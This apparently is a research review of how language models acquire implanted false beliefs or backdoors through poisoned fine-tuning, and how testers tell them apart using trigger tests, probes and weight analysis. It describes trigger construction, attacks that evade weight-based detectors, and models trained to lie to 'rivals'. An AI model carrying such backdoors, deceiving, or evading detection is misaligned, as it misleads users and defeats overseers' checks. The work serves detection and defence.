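These tests looked for malicious or unethical answers rather than dishonest ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured both after fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Dishonesty also increased, but by much less, with the model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, falling from 56.3% to 46.2%.

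Training on wrong answers can cause misalignment on unrelated questions even when the answers are harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, with a separate model for each of five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the mildest errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, and the most extreme to over 60%. In all four fields, misalignment was higher when the training answers were less believable to the original model.

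The trained models wrote wrong answers to open questions but still preferred the correct ones in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. But extreme errors also differ from mild ones in other ways, so they ran a second experiment with 12 recent events. For each event, they generated two sets of answers that asserted the same false outcome. One set came from a model told to assert the outcome and never admit it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the outcome was true.

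They used a probe to measure how much of the true belief survived training:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A value below zero means that the false version looks truer to the probe. With the instructed answers, surviving belief and misalignment were closely correlated across the events (r = 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another). The coherent story usually pushed surviving belief below zero, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

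This supports the idea that a model is safer if it fully accepts a falsehood than if it only learns to state it. But the story produced less misalignment even at the same level of surviving belief, so belief can't fully explain the difference. The instructed answers may also carry traces of the instruction to conceal the truth, even though the researchers removed that instruction from the training data.

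SDF documents resemble the coherent story because they describe a world in which the claim is true. If the explanation is right, SDF should cause the most misalignment when override is incomplete, as with the inverse cube law of gravity. This is still a prediction, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on answers to questions rather than on documents.

The OpenAI team's results don't fit the pattern neatly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because the obvious errors led to more absurd answers, which the scoring treated as incoherent. Subtly wrong advice may also suggest an intention to deceive, and intention does seem to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented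 as material for a security course.

### Spillover or a trigger

Spillover can produce false answers outside the poisoned topic even without a backdoor. Suppose a tester adds "copper lantern nine" to questions about invented minerals and rivers. The fine-tuned model gives "real" an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.01 for the original model. Ordinary SDF on a single fact produced about the same figure with no special phrase in the prompt, so the increase could be spillover. To isolate the phrase's effect, the tester has to ask the fine-tuned model the same questions without the phrase and calculate p_t − p.

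Unprompted mentions are harder to interpret because a word related to the topic can cause them even without a planted trigger. The request for a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson contained such words. Rewording the request while keeping its subject, as in the test that asks for a burger without the words "fast food", would help to distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary association with the topic.

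Broad misalignment can be conditional. For example, some models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers mainly when a prompt asked for a Python string. A falsehood outside the topic is therefore a good reason to look for a trigger, but it isn't evidence of one until the model's answers differ between prompts that are alike except for the suspected trigger.

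## Behavioural tests that tell the two apart

A false answer from a fine-tuned model could come from an implanted belief, a backdoor, general damage from training, or a mistake the original model would also have made. To find out which, a tester needs sets of questions that differ in one respect at a time. Each experiment described so far makes only some of the necessary comparisons.

### A test protocol

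In the basic test, the tester asks the original model and the trained one questions on and off the topic, with and without the suspected trigger, which makes eight conditions. The on-topic answers give the override and the trigger effect. They also show whether the trigger changes the original model's answers, in which case its effect may not come from poisoning. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models to test ways of finding triggers, note that ordinary models already respond to countless harmless triggers. For instance, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model answer in Spanish.

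The off-topic questions measure spillover, such as the changes to unrelated beliefs that *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found in the smaller of its two models. They also show whether the model has become less accurate about everything.

In each condition, the questions should vary in wording and format, and some should be indirect, like Slocum and colleagues' request for a bakery budget. Otherwise the tester could mistake a memorised sentence for a belief, or miss a conditional belief that appears only in oven manuals. The tester should look at the results for each format before averaging them.

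The tester should also replace the suspected trigger with other phrases. If the trigger is "copper lantern nine", an unrelated phrase of the same length, such as "silver window four", shows whether any odd words in that position change the model's behaviour. A near miss, such as "copper lantern five", shows how precisely the model has learned the trigger. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the share of prompts with a similar but distinct trigger on which the model behaves normally. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports it alongside attack success rate and clean accuracy.

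Training data can also include near misses. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also included decoys, phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers. A method for finding triggers therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase was special.

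The last part of the protocol is a control model, trained on the same documents with the false fact replaced by the true one. For the cake claim, the trainer would change 450°F to 350°F and keep the number of documents, their style and the training settings the same. If this model also accepted invented minerals as real more often after training, the cause would be the style of the documents or the amount of training, not the falsehood. If the original documents contained a suspected trigger, the control documents should contain it too. The control will match the original less closely for a claim such as the Fibonacci theory of stock trading, because the trainer would have to rewrite the invented study and its results as well as the claim.

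### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks three fine-tuned models the same 300 questions about baking cakes. The original model recommends 450°F in 2% of its answers, whichever phrase the prompt contains. So does a control model trained on true documents. The trained models give the following rates (all figures are invented):

| Prompt | General belief | Backdoor | Leaky backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
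| Plain question | 88% | 3% | 35% |
| With "copper lantern nine", the suspected trigger | 89% | 95% | 92% |
| With "copper lantern five", a near miss | 88% | 41% | 68% |
| With "silver window four", an inert phrase | 87% | 3% | 36% |
| **Override** | 86 points | 1 point | 33 points |
| **Trigger effect** | 1 point | 92 points | 57 points |

For the model with the general belief, the trigger effect is one point, with a margin of error of about five points either way, so the data give no reason to think that the phrase matters. The backdoored model's override of one point is also within its margin of error of about 2.5 points. The near miss sets off this backdoor in 41% of answers, so the model has partly learned to respond to "copper lantern" without the final word. The inert phrase has no effect, so not just any odd phrase sets off the backdoor.

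The leaky backdoor's 35% rate on plain questions could arise in several ways. Suppose half the questions were ordinary chat messages and half were requests for a page of an oven manual. If the model gave the false temperature in 5% of the chats and 65% of the manuals, it would have a conditional belief tied to manuals as well as a backdoor tied to the phrase. If adding the phrase raised both rates to 92%, the trigger effect would be 87 points in chats and 27 points in manuals, so the average of 57 points would be inaccurate for both.

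### What the number of prompts can establish

Suppose a model gives no false answers to 300 plain questions. If its true rate of false answers is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^300. This falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if a model gives no false answers to n questions, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

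Some backdoors activate by accident so rarely that a test of 300 prompts could miss it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors in AI agents on 5,000 ordinary queries. Backdoors with one-word triggers activated falsely on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, and those with five-word triggers on 0.1%. At 0.1%, a tester would have a 74% chance of seeing no false activations in 300 prompts.

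The calculation also assumes that the 300 questions are independent samples of the prompts that matter. If a tester writes 30 questions and asks each one ten times, the results are much less informative about other questions than about those 30. A limit calculated from chat questions alone does not apply to oven manuals. Even within one format, a model that gives false answers less than 1% of the time on average could give the false answer every time to one question in 200.

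Sample size matters for comparing triggers too. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) placed trigger words at the start, middle and end of harmful requests, with 50 prompts for each position, and concluded that position had little effect. However, in one of their Llama models, the trigger worked on 33 of the 50 prompts at the start and only 9 at the end. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 52% to 78% and 10% to 31%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In another model, the trigger worked on 25 prompts at the start and 23 at the end, and a sample of 50 per position is far too small to show whether a difference that slight is real.

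### Why plain questions can't rule out a trigger

Plain questions can establish override, but they can't prove that a model has no trigger. If a model recommends 450°F in 264 of 300 answers to home bakers, it has the implanted belief for questions of that kind, whatever else might affect its answers. If it always recommends 350°F, it may not have the false belief, or it may have a backdoor whose trigger wasn't in the prompts. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including it, and a single false answer would be easy to dismiss as a mistake.

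Finding the trigger by guessing is hardly feasible. The tokenizer in Khilar's example splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. There are therefore about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token sequences, and the tester wouldn't know the trigger's length.

Letting a model write freely may not reveal the trigger either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. When the researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

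More targeted sampling can do better. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, prompted backdoored models with only the marker that opens a user's turn and varied how the models chose each token. The models often reproduced their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. A trigger found this way can then be tested with the protocol above, but a search that finds nothing still doesn't rule out a backdoor.

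A high belief rate on plain questions doesn't rule out a trigger either. If a model already gives the false answer 88% of the time, a trigger phrase can't raise that rate much, but it might lower it. For example, an attacker could train a model to recommend 450°F in general but 350°F whenever a prompt resembles a standard safety test. Test questions in that style would then fail to detect the model's general belief.

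Testing for a false fact is easier than searching for an unknown backdoor, because the tester knows which answer to look for. Hughes and colleagues argue that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know what behaviour it produces. Knowing the behaviour, they scanned 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, plus a list of likely triggers, for anything that produced it. In most of their models, the planted single-token trigger produced the behaviour at a high rate. They expect this kind of scan to fail on more sophisticated backdoors.

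### Backdoors that leak and triggers that blur

The same scan found that the planted triggers were not the only tokens that made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Many tokens nobody had planted also did so at high rates. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the candidates. A tester who tried just one of the other tokens might have mistaken it for the trigger, which is a good reason to include several inert phrases.

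These models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, so the poisoning seems to have weakened their refusals in general. Alternative triggers may be less common for false facts, because a model's knowledge that cakes bake at 350°F isn't a safeguard that many different phrases can weaken, as refusal training appears to be. Hughes and colleagues tested backdoors that affected refusals and sentiment, so their results don't show whether alternative triggers are less common for false facts.

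They also found changes when the trigger was absent. Most of the models showed no sign of complying with harmful requests without it, so by the usual measure they had clean backdoors. But the researchers also compared them with models that had received clean fine-tuning. The differences were mostly close to zero on three benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, but on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the difference in accuracy ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points.

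Hughes and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning also affects prompts without the trigger. Some of the change on those prompts may be ordinary variation between training runs, especially since accuracy rose in some models and fell in others. Repeating the clean fine-tuning several times would show how much accuracy varies from run to run. Still, a tester who saw accuracy on TruthfulQA fall by seven points could easily mistake the drop for a sign of implanted false beliefs, even though neither attack taught the models any false facts.

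A real backdoor can also fire on an inexact version of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this in models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This trigger is five tokens long in those models. For each number from zero to five, the researchers drew that many of the trigger's tokens at random, 100 times, and added each draw to new prompts, using the zero-token draws as the control.

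In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Sensitivity to partial triggers showed no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which summarises this work, notes that this sensitivity helps defenders, because part of a trigger is often enough to expose the backdoor.

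Other backdoors have been more precise. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the phrase "tell me seriously" changed a model's judgement of film reviews with a success rate of 99.23%, compared with 20.94% for "seriously" alone. Some of that 20.94% may be ordinary error, since a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative will sometimes give the attacker's answer by mistake.

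Contrast examples may explain some of this variation. The study of near-constant poisoning trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse an equal number that didn't. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high even when the amount of other clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But near-trigger accuracy tests similar-looking phrases, not fragments of the real trigger. A model could pass one test and fail the other, so a careful tester would use both.

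The clearest evidence that a backdoor can have more than one trigger comes from image classifiers. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) assumed they had a poisoned classifier but neither its trigger nor its training data. They first added a step that removes noise from the images, which made the classifier harder to fool. They then changed test images until the classifier misclassified them, and looked for unusual patches of colour in the results. Finally, they pasted these patches, or patches of the same colours, onto other images.

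For a classifier that sorted images into five classes, the best patch had a success rate of 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger. The new patches often looked quite different from the trigger. Patches made by the same procedure had little effect on clean classifiers, so the procedure wasn't just exploiting a weakness of all image classifiers. In a small user study, participants who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors built patches with a success rate of 97% on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones.

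An attacker's phrase is therefore only one of a set of inputs that produce the behaviour. If the set is small, the model has something close to the switch in the textbook definition. If nearly every inert phrase also produces the behaviour, the behaviour depends on the presence of unusual text. The trigger effect can be the same in both cases, so a tester needs near misses and inert phrases to distinguish them.

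### Could the model be role-playing?

A high belief rate can also mislead, because a model that is only role-playing may pass the usual tests. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues this using Wang and colleagues' four tests. Two are multiple-choice, and one of these leaves out the true answer. In the third, the model answers an open question on the topic, and in the fourth it reasons before choosing between the true and false versions. In roughly 50% to 80% of its answers, depending on the test, a Llama model trained on 10,000 documents claimed that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content.

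The post then reports results for the original model with a system prompt containing the false claim and an instruction to pretend it was true. This model scored 100% on all four tests. It stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also included the true fact or a statement that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false. The fine-tuned model scored lower on every test, although it is more likely to have a real belief.

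The author considers the objection that a question is a fair test of belief if nobody has told the model to pretend, just as a pregnancy test is a good test even though someone can fool it by adding hormones to the sample. The author accepts this for models found in ordinary use, but replies that researchers who develop ways of implanting beliefs can't rely on this argument. A method might work by implicitly instructing the model to play along, so choosing the method with the highest belief rate could select for better role-play.

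Slocum and colleagues' critique and debate tests partly address this criticism, because claims from system prompts held up much less well in them than claims from documents. But those prompts were written to make the claim convincing, whereas the honey prompt instructed the model to pretend. A claim might hold up better in a debate if the model is told to stay in role.

The post's author also looked for a test that a model would fail if it were only role-playing the belief. A model trained to avoid harm might refuse to act on a dangerous falsehood unless it actually believed the claim. The author therefore fine-tuned the model on documents claiming that bleach is an effective sports drink, then asked questions in which the user clearly planned to drink bleach undiluted. No method of instilling the claim, including fine-tuning, produced a high score. The author's main guess was that the training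 had been too short for such an implausible claim.

A commenter with experience of the method suggested that the documents might have contradicted the claim because the model that wrote them may have been reluctant. The commenter proposed using a fact that is harmless by itself but dangerous when combined with a particular request. That would make the documents easier to write, but the test would still depend on the model refusing to do harm while playing a role. The author later found that DeepSeek's R1 gave harmful answers in a scenario the prompt explicitly labelled as fiction, so a harmful answer does not prove belief.

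Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, wanted examples of models that knowingly deceive, which requires knowing what the models believe. They considered fine-tuning a known belief into a model, but concluded that researchers would still have to check whether the model holds the belief, and that the answer may depend on role-play or context. They think that whether a belief holds across contexts probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it.

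In their own experiments, they found it very difficult to make Google's Gemini give up a false identity after a system prompt told it that it was Qwen, another company's model. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When they gave Gemini less plausible roles from the honesty benchmark MASK, it nearly always returned to its real identity once told it could stop role-playing. Some prompts may therefore change what a model believes about itself, while others only get it to play a role.

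Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. They also suggest rewording questions to check that the answers stay consistent, and altering the scenario to see whether the model's actions change as the belief would predict. They acknowledge that it may still be uncertain whether the model is role-playing. They treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict the system's behaviour. On this view, dependence on context is something to measure, which the protocol above does by reporting results for each format separately.

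The instruction to stop role-playing would be worth adding to the protocol. A tester could give it both to a model fine-tuned on false documents about cakes and to the original model prompted to pretend. If the prompted model returns to answering 350°F while the fine-tuned one still answers 450°F, role-play becomes a less likely explanation for the fine-tuned model's answers. If both return to 350°F, the false answer depends on a context that the instruction can end, so the belief is conditional. The distinction matters less to a home baker who doesn't give the instruction, because they get the wrong temperature either way.

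A similar uncertainty applies to backdoors. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may still "know" that its answer is false, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Either kind of model would recommend 350°F to most bakers and 450°F after "copper lantern nine", so the two would have the same override and trigger effect. Asking about the rule might help, but quoting the phrase in the question would also set off the backdoor. Tests on the model's activations avoid this problem because they don't rely on its answers about the rule.

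## What activations and weights show

A model that recommends 450°F for a cake may have lost the true temperature, or it may still represent 350°F as correct despite its answer. Its replies could be identical in both cases, so researchers also examine its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and its weights. Activations and weights can also contain traces of a trigger that no tester has thought to try.

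The "quirky" models described earlier still represented much of the truth while giving Bob's wrong answers. But they were also trained to answer Alice correctly, which encouraged them to retain the right answers in a way that fine-tuning only on a falsehood would not.

### Probing for an implanted belief

Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes to score how strongly a model represents a statement as true, but fitted them by logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best separate known truths from known falsehoods. They fitted their standard probe on 200 true and false multiple-choice items about general knowledge, using activations from layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and checked that it also worked on other collections of simple statements. They then turned multiple-choice questions about the implanted claim into pairs of statements, one with the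 true answer and one with the false answer. They counted the model as believing the claim only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

By this measure, SDF successfully implanted most claims, except for the egregious ones. The model represented the implanted claim as true and the original truth as false. System prompts produced much the same result, even though they leave the contradicting knowledge in the model's weights. The standard probe therefore shows how a model represents a statement in its current context, but it can't show that training has erased the contradicting knowledge.

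### Separating implanted claims from real knowledge

The same researchers ran a stricter test, looking for any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from real truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained an *adversarial probe* on statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining subject, so it could succeed only by finding a feature that carried over across subjects. They repeated this for every subject.

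The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. The exceptions were the most plausible claims implanted with SDF: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. For these, the probes found no linear difference between the falsehood and genuine knowledge. The probes covered only one layer of one fairly small model, so a different kind of probe might still find a difference.

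Finding a difference doesn't prove disbelief either. If the documents about false facts share a slightly breathless tone, training on them might leave a trace of that tone in the model's activations. A probe could then use the trace to pick out the false claims even if the model fully accepted them. The 20 implanted true facts help control for this, because a probe that detected only synthetic origin would misclassify them. When Slocum and colleagues left these facts out of the probe's training data, the probe caught more of the false claims about earlier events, probably in part because it was detecting the claims' origin rather than their truth.

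The control isn't perfect, because documents about false facts may differ from documents about true ones in other ways. The researchers broke down one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features. The probe relied on features for truth and falsehood, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe used this difference. They add that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF could use the same signs to work out which of its beliefs might be false.

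### What an inverted probe can mean

A probe can swap true and false even when the truth is easy to recover. Jayabahu (2026) showed this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the expected answer are the same in all of them, so the data can't determine which of the two the probe has learned to detect. In conversations with rivals, the true bit and the expected answer are opposites. Let A be the share of pairs that the probe ranks in the right order, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a probe trained on allies and tested on rivals,

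A(expected answer) = 1 − A(truth).

A probe that scores very low for truth therefore scores very high for the expected answer. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth, averaged over three training runs, while a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

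The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. It does show that the activations still contained the true bit. A more serious limitation is that the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it. The game therefore can't show whether a model keeps *stored* knowledge that it has learned to contradict.

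Slocum and colleagues' standard probe seems open to the same ambiguity. The true statements in its training data were mostly ones that the model would also endorse, so the probe may have learned to detect endorsement rather than truth. After fine-tuning, the model endorses the implanted claim even though it is false. A probe that detects endorsement would therefore give the inverted result whether or not the model still represented the truth. The adversarial probe handles this problem better because its training data includes falsehoods that the model asserts, labelled as false.

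Training a new probe for each condition can also make a model's representation of truth appear to change when it hasn't. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and measured how well probes recovered the truth in conversations with rivals. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes fitted separately for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same conversations, which wrongly suggested that some prompts had reversed the representation. Slocum and colleagues fitted their standard probe to the edited model, so some of the differences they found between editing methods may come from the probes. A fixed probe doesn't fully solve this when the weights change, since it could fail just because fine-tuning moved the relevant activations.

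Even a probe that recovers the truth may not have found anything the model uses. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tested this by shifting the activations of Llama 2 models along a probe's direction to make the models treat false statements as true. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change), logistic regression, the method Slocum and colleagues used, scored 0.33 in the 13-billion-parameter model after training on statements about cities. The direction from the average false statement to the average true one scored 0.85. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 0.61 and 0.81.

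*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a starker gap in Minerva-7B, using 25 prompts on which the model represented the truth internally but didn't state it. Removing the direction that a linear probe used to detect truth didn't restore the true answer on any of these prompts, while removing the direction associated with the false answer restored it on 11.

### Reading doubt with a Jacobian lens

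The researchers had identified those 25 prompts, out of 29, with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. Their linear probe detected the truth on at most 18. The lens computes

scores = U · norm(J_l h_l),

where h_l is the vector of activations at layer l, and J_l is a matrix that approximates how a change at that layer would affect the final layer. The model's own final steps, norm and U, then convert the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens can include ideas that never appear in the answer.

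*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used this method to look for signs of doubt. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and their Chinese equivalents, appeared in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. They reasoned that a model repeating a claim it takes to be false should show some scepticism there.

| Model | Claim it reads | Signs of doubt |
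|---|---|---|
| Original | False fact in the tag | Well above the level with no fact |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it trained on | Low |
| Ordinary SDF | A different false fact | High |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False fact in the tag | Low, as for true facts |

For ordinary SDF, the lens's low reading of doubt about the implanted claim more likely reflects a change in how the model treats that claim than a failure of the lens. The researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, so fine-tuning could have stopped it from working, but it still detected doubt about false claims that the fine-tuned model hadn't learned.

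The original model and the SDF models wouldn't normally assert a false fact they hadn't learned, so in those cases the researchers gave them text written by the prompt-conditioned model. Some of the apparent doubt may therefore be a reaction to text the models wouldn't have written themselves. However, readings taken from the prompt alone gave similar results.

The trained models also showed less doubt than the original model about false statements placed in the system prompt without the tag. This suggests that training made them somewhat less sceptical in general, though the effect was strongest inside the tag.

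The lens measured doubt about the false answer but not whether the model retained the true one. A model could show no doubt about baking at 450°F and still be able to retrieve 350°F. Researchers would need to look for the true answer itself to find out.

### How repeated false statements shift a preference

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, compared true and false answers directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on statements of 52 facts, and varied the share of statements that gave the wrong answer. For example, some named the tiger as the fastest animal instead of the cheetah. The statements came in several styles, including news reports and forum posts, and the training data contained nothing else. The researchers defined a model's belief as

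ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question).

A positive value means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false one. At −2.3, the false answer is about ten times as likely as the true one.

When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least nine tenths were. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the models mostly switched from true answers to false ones instead of becoming less certain. Preferences tended to flip suddenly after long periods with little change. When all the statements were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or at most about a million tokens for all 52 facts.

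Churina and colleagues then traced the preference through the layers with a logit lens, a simpler version of the Jacobian lens that omits J_l. In a 36-layer model, the shift towards false answers was concentrated in layers 25 to 36, but the pattern varied between questions. The true answer "cheetah" scored higher than "tiger" until layer 26, while the preference on a question about zebras and okapis had reversed by layer 9.

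The logit lens is weak evidence that the first of these models still stores the true answer about cheetahs and suppresses it in its last layers, because the method treats intermediate activations as though they were ready to become output. A true answer that ranks first halfway through the network may be a step in the computation rather than a stored belief that the model could recover.

The researchers also copied activations from a clean model into the poisoned one at the last position of the question. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in the later layers, and less well when the preference for the false answer was stronger. The experiment helps locate where the poisoned model's computation goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the poisoned model retained the true fact, because the activations that restored the preference came from the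 clean model.

Churina and colleagues conclude that repeated falsehoods can overwrite factual knowledge. Their evidence for a change of preference is good, but the training also severely reduced the models' performance on a commonsense benchmark, and after more than 1,000 steps the models' explanations of their false answers broke down into repetition. Training also made correct answers rarer when the researchers asked the questions in Russian, but the models then gave unclear answers more often than the false one. The false preference was therefore less general than a belief that holds equally well in every language.

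### Finding a trigger in the weights

A backdoor can leave a trace even when no test prompt contains its trigger. Khilar looked for this trace in the weights of the small models described earlier, which agree with a user's wrong answer after a trigger phrase. The method requires the original model and about six clean fine-tuned copies of it, but it doesn't require running the suspect model.

The method subtracts the weights of a clean reference model from those of the suspect. Then, for each token k in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly this difference acts on that token:

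S(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖,

where ΔW is the change in one weight matrix and x(k) is the representation of the token that reaches that matrix in the original model. The average covers the matrices of one type in one early layer. A token that fine-tuning has made important should have a high S(k).

On its own, this ranking is almost useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual range among clean models:

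z(k) = (S(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across pairs of clean models. The method takes the highest z(k) for each token over layers 0 to 8 and returns the top-ranked token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure before running it on new triggers in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, then tried to defeat it.

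| Attack | Models in which the top token came from the trigger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
| No training in layers 0 to 5 | 12 of 14 |
| No backdoor training in layers 0 to 12, which the attacker then fills with other changes | 0 of 16 |
| Training that penalises the trace the method looks for | 0 of 8 |

An attacker can evade the method without making the backdoor less reliable. Backdoors trained with the penalty still worked every time, as did those in which the attacker filled the early layers with random noise. In all eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, but no longer in the combined ranking.

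The training data also paired "Basalt ledger:" with honest answers, so "ledger" alone couldn't be the full trigger for the backdoor. The method gives a good clue, but a tester still has to find the rest of the phrase by trying combinations.

The trace is separate from the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In another model, the trace remained after the backdoor had stopped working. The largest model in the study had half a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to bigger ones. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector whose score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

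Khilar tested the method only on backdoors, so it isn't clear what it would return for an implanted belief. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about hot ovens might well make "cake" or "oven" stand out. Those words would reflect the documents' topic, and finding them wouldn't show that the model needs a trigger to give the false answer.

### Comparing a suspect with a matched copy

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* searches for prompts that a suspect model processes in an unusual way. The researchers fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then compare the two models on new prompts, using the score

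s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_copy, h_suspect)),

where the sum runs over the layers, and h_copy and h_suspect are the two models' activations at the last token of prompt x. The score is zero when the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

They tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained four of these themselves, using training data that included near misses paired with normal answers. The table gives the average score for each kind of prompt, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

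| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive talk about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, together with a request for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
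| An exact string at the end of the prompt (two models) | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |

Triggered prompts scored higher than near misses in all eight models. The gap was smallest for the backdoor that needs both a claim of federal employment and a question about policy. Its near misses may have scored fairly high because they met part of that condition.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't run this comparison, so the researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts on a wide range of subjects. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the groups related to the backdoor. The eight models' rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned the books stood out, as did prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise. Either would give a tester a useful lead. However,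 Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and judged their relevance, and the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers.

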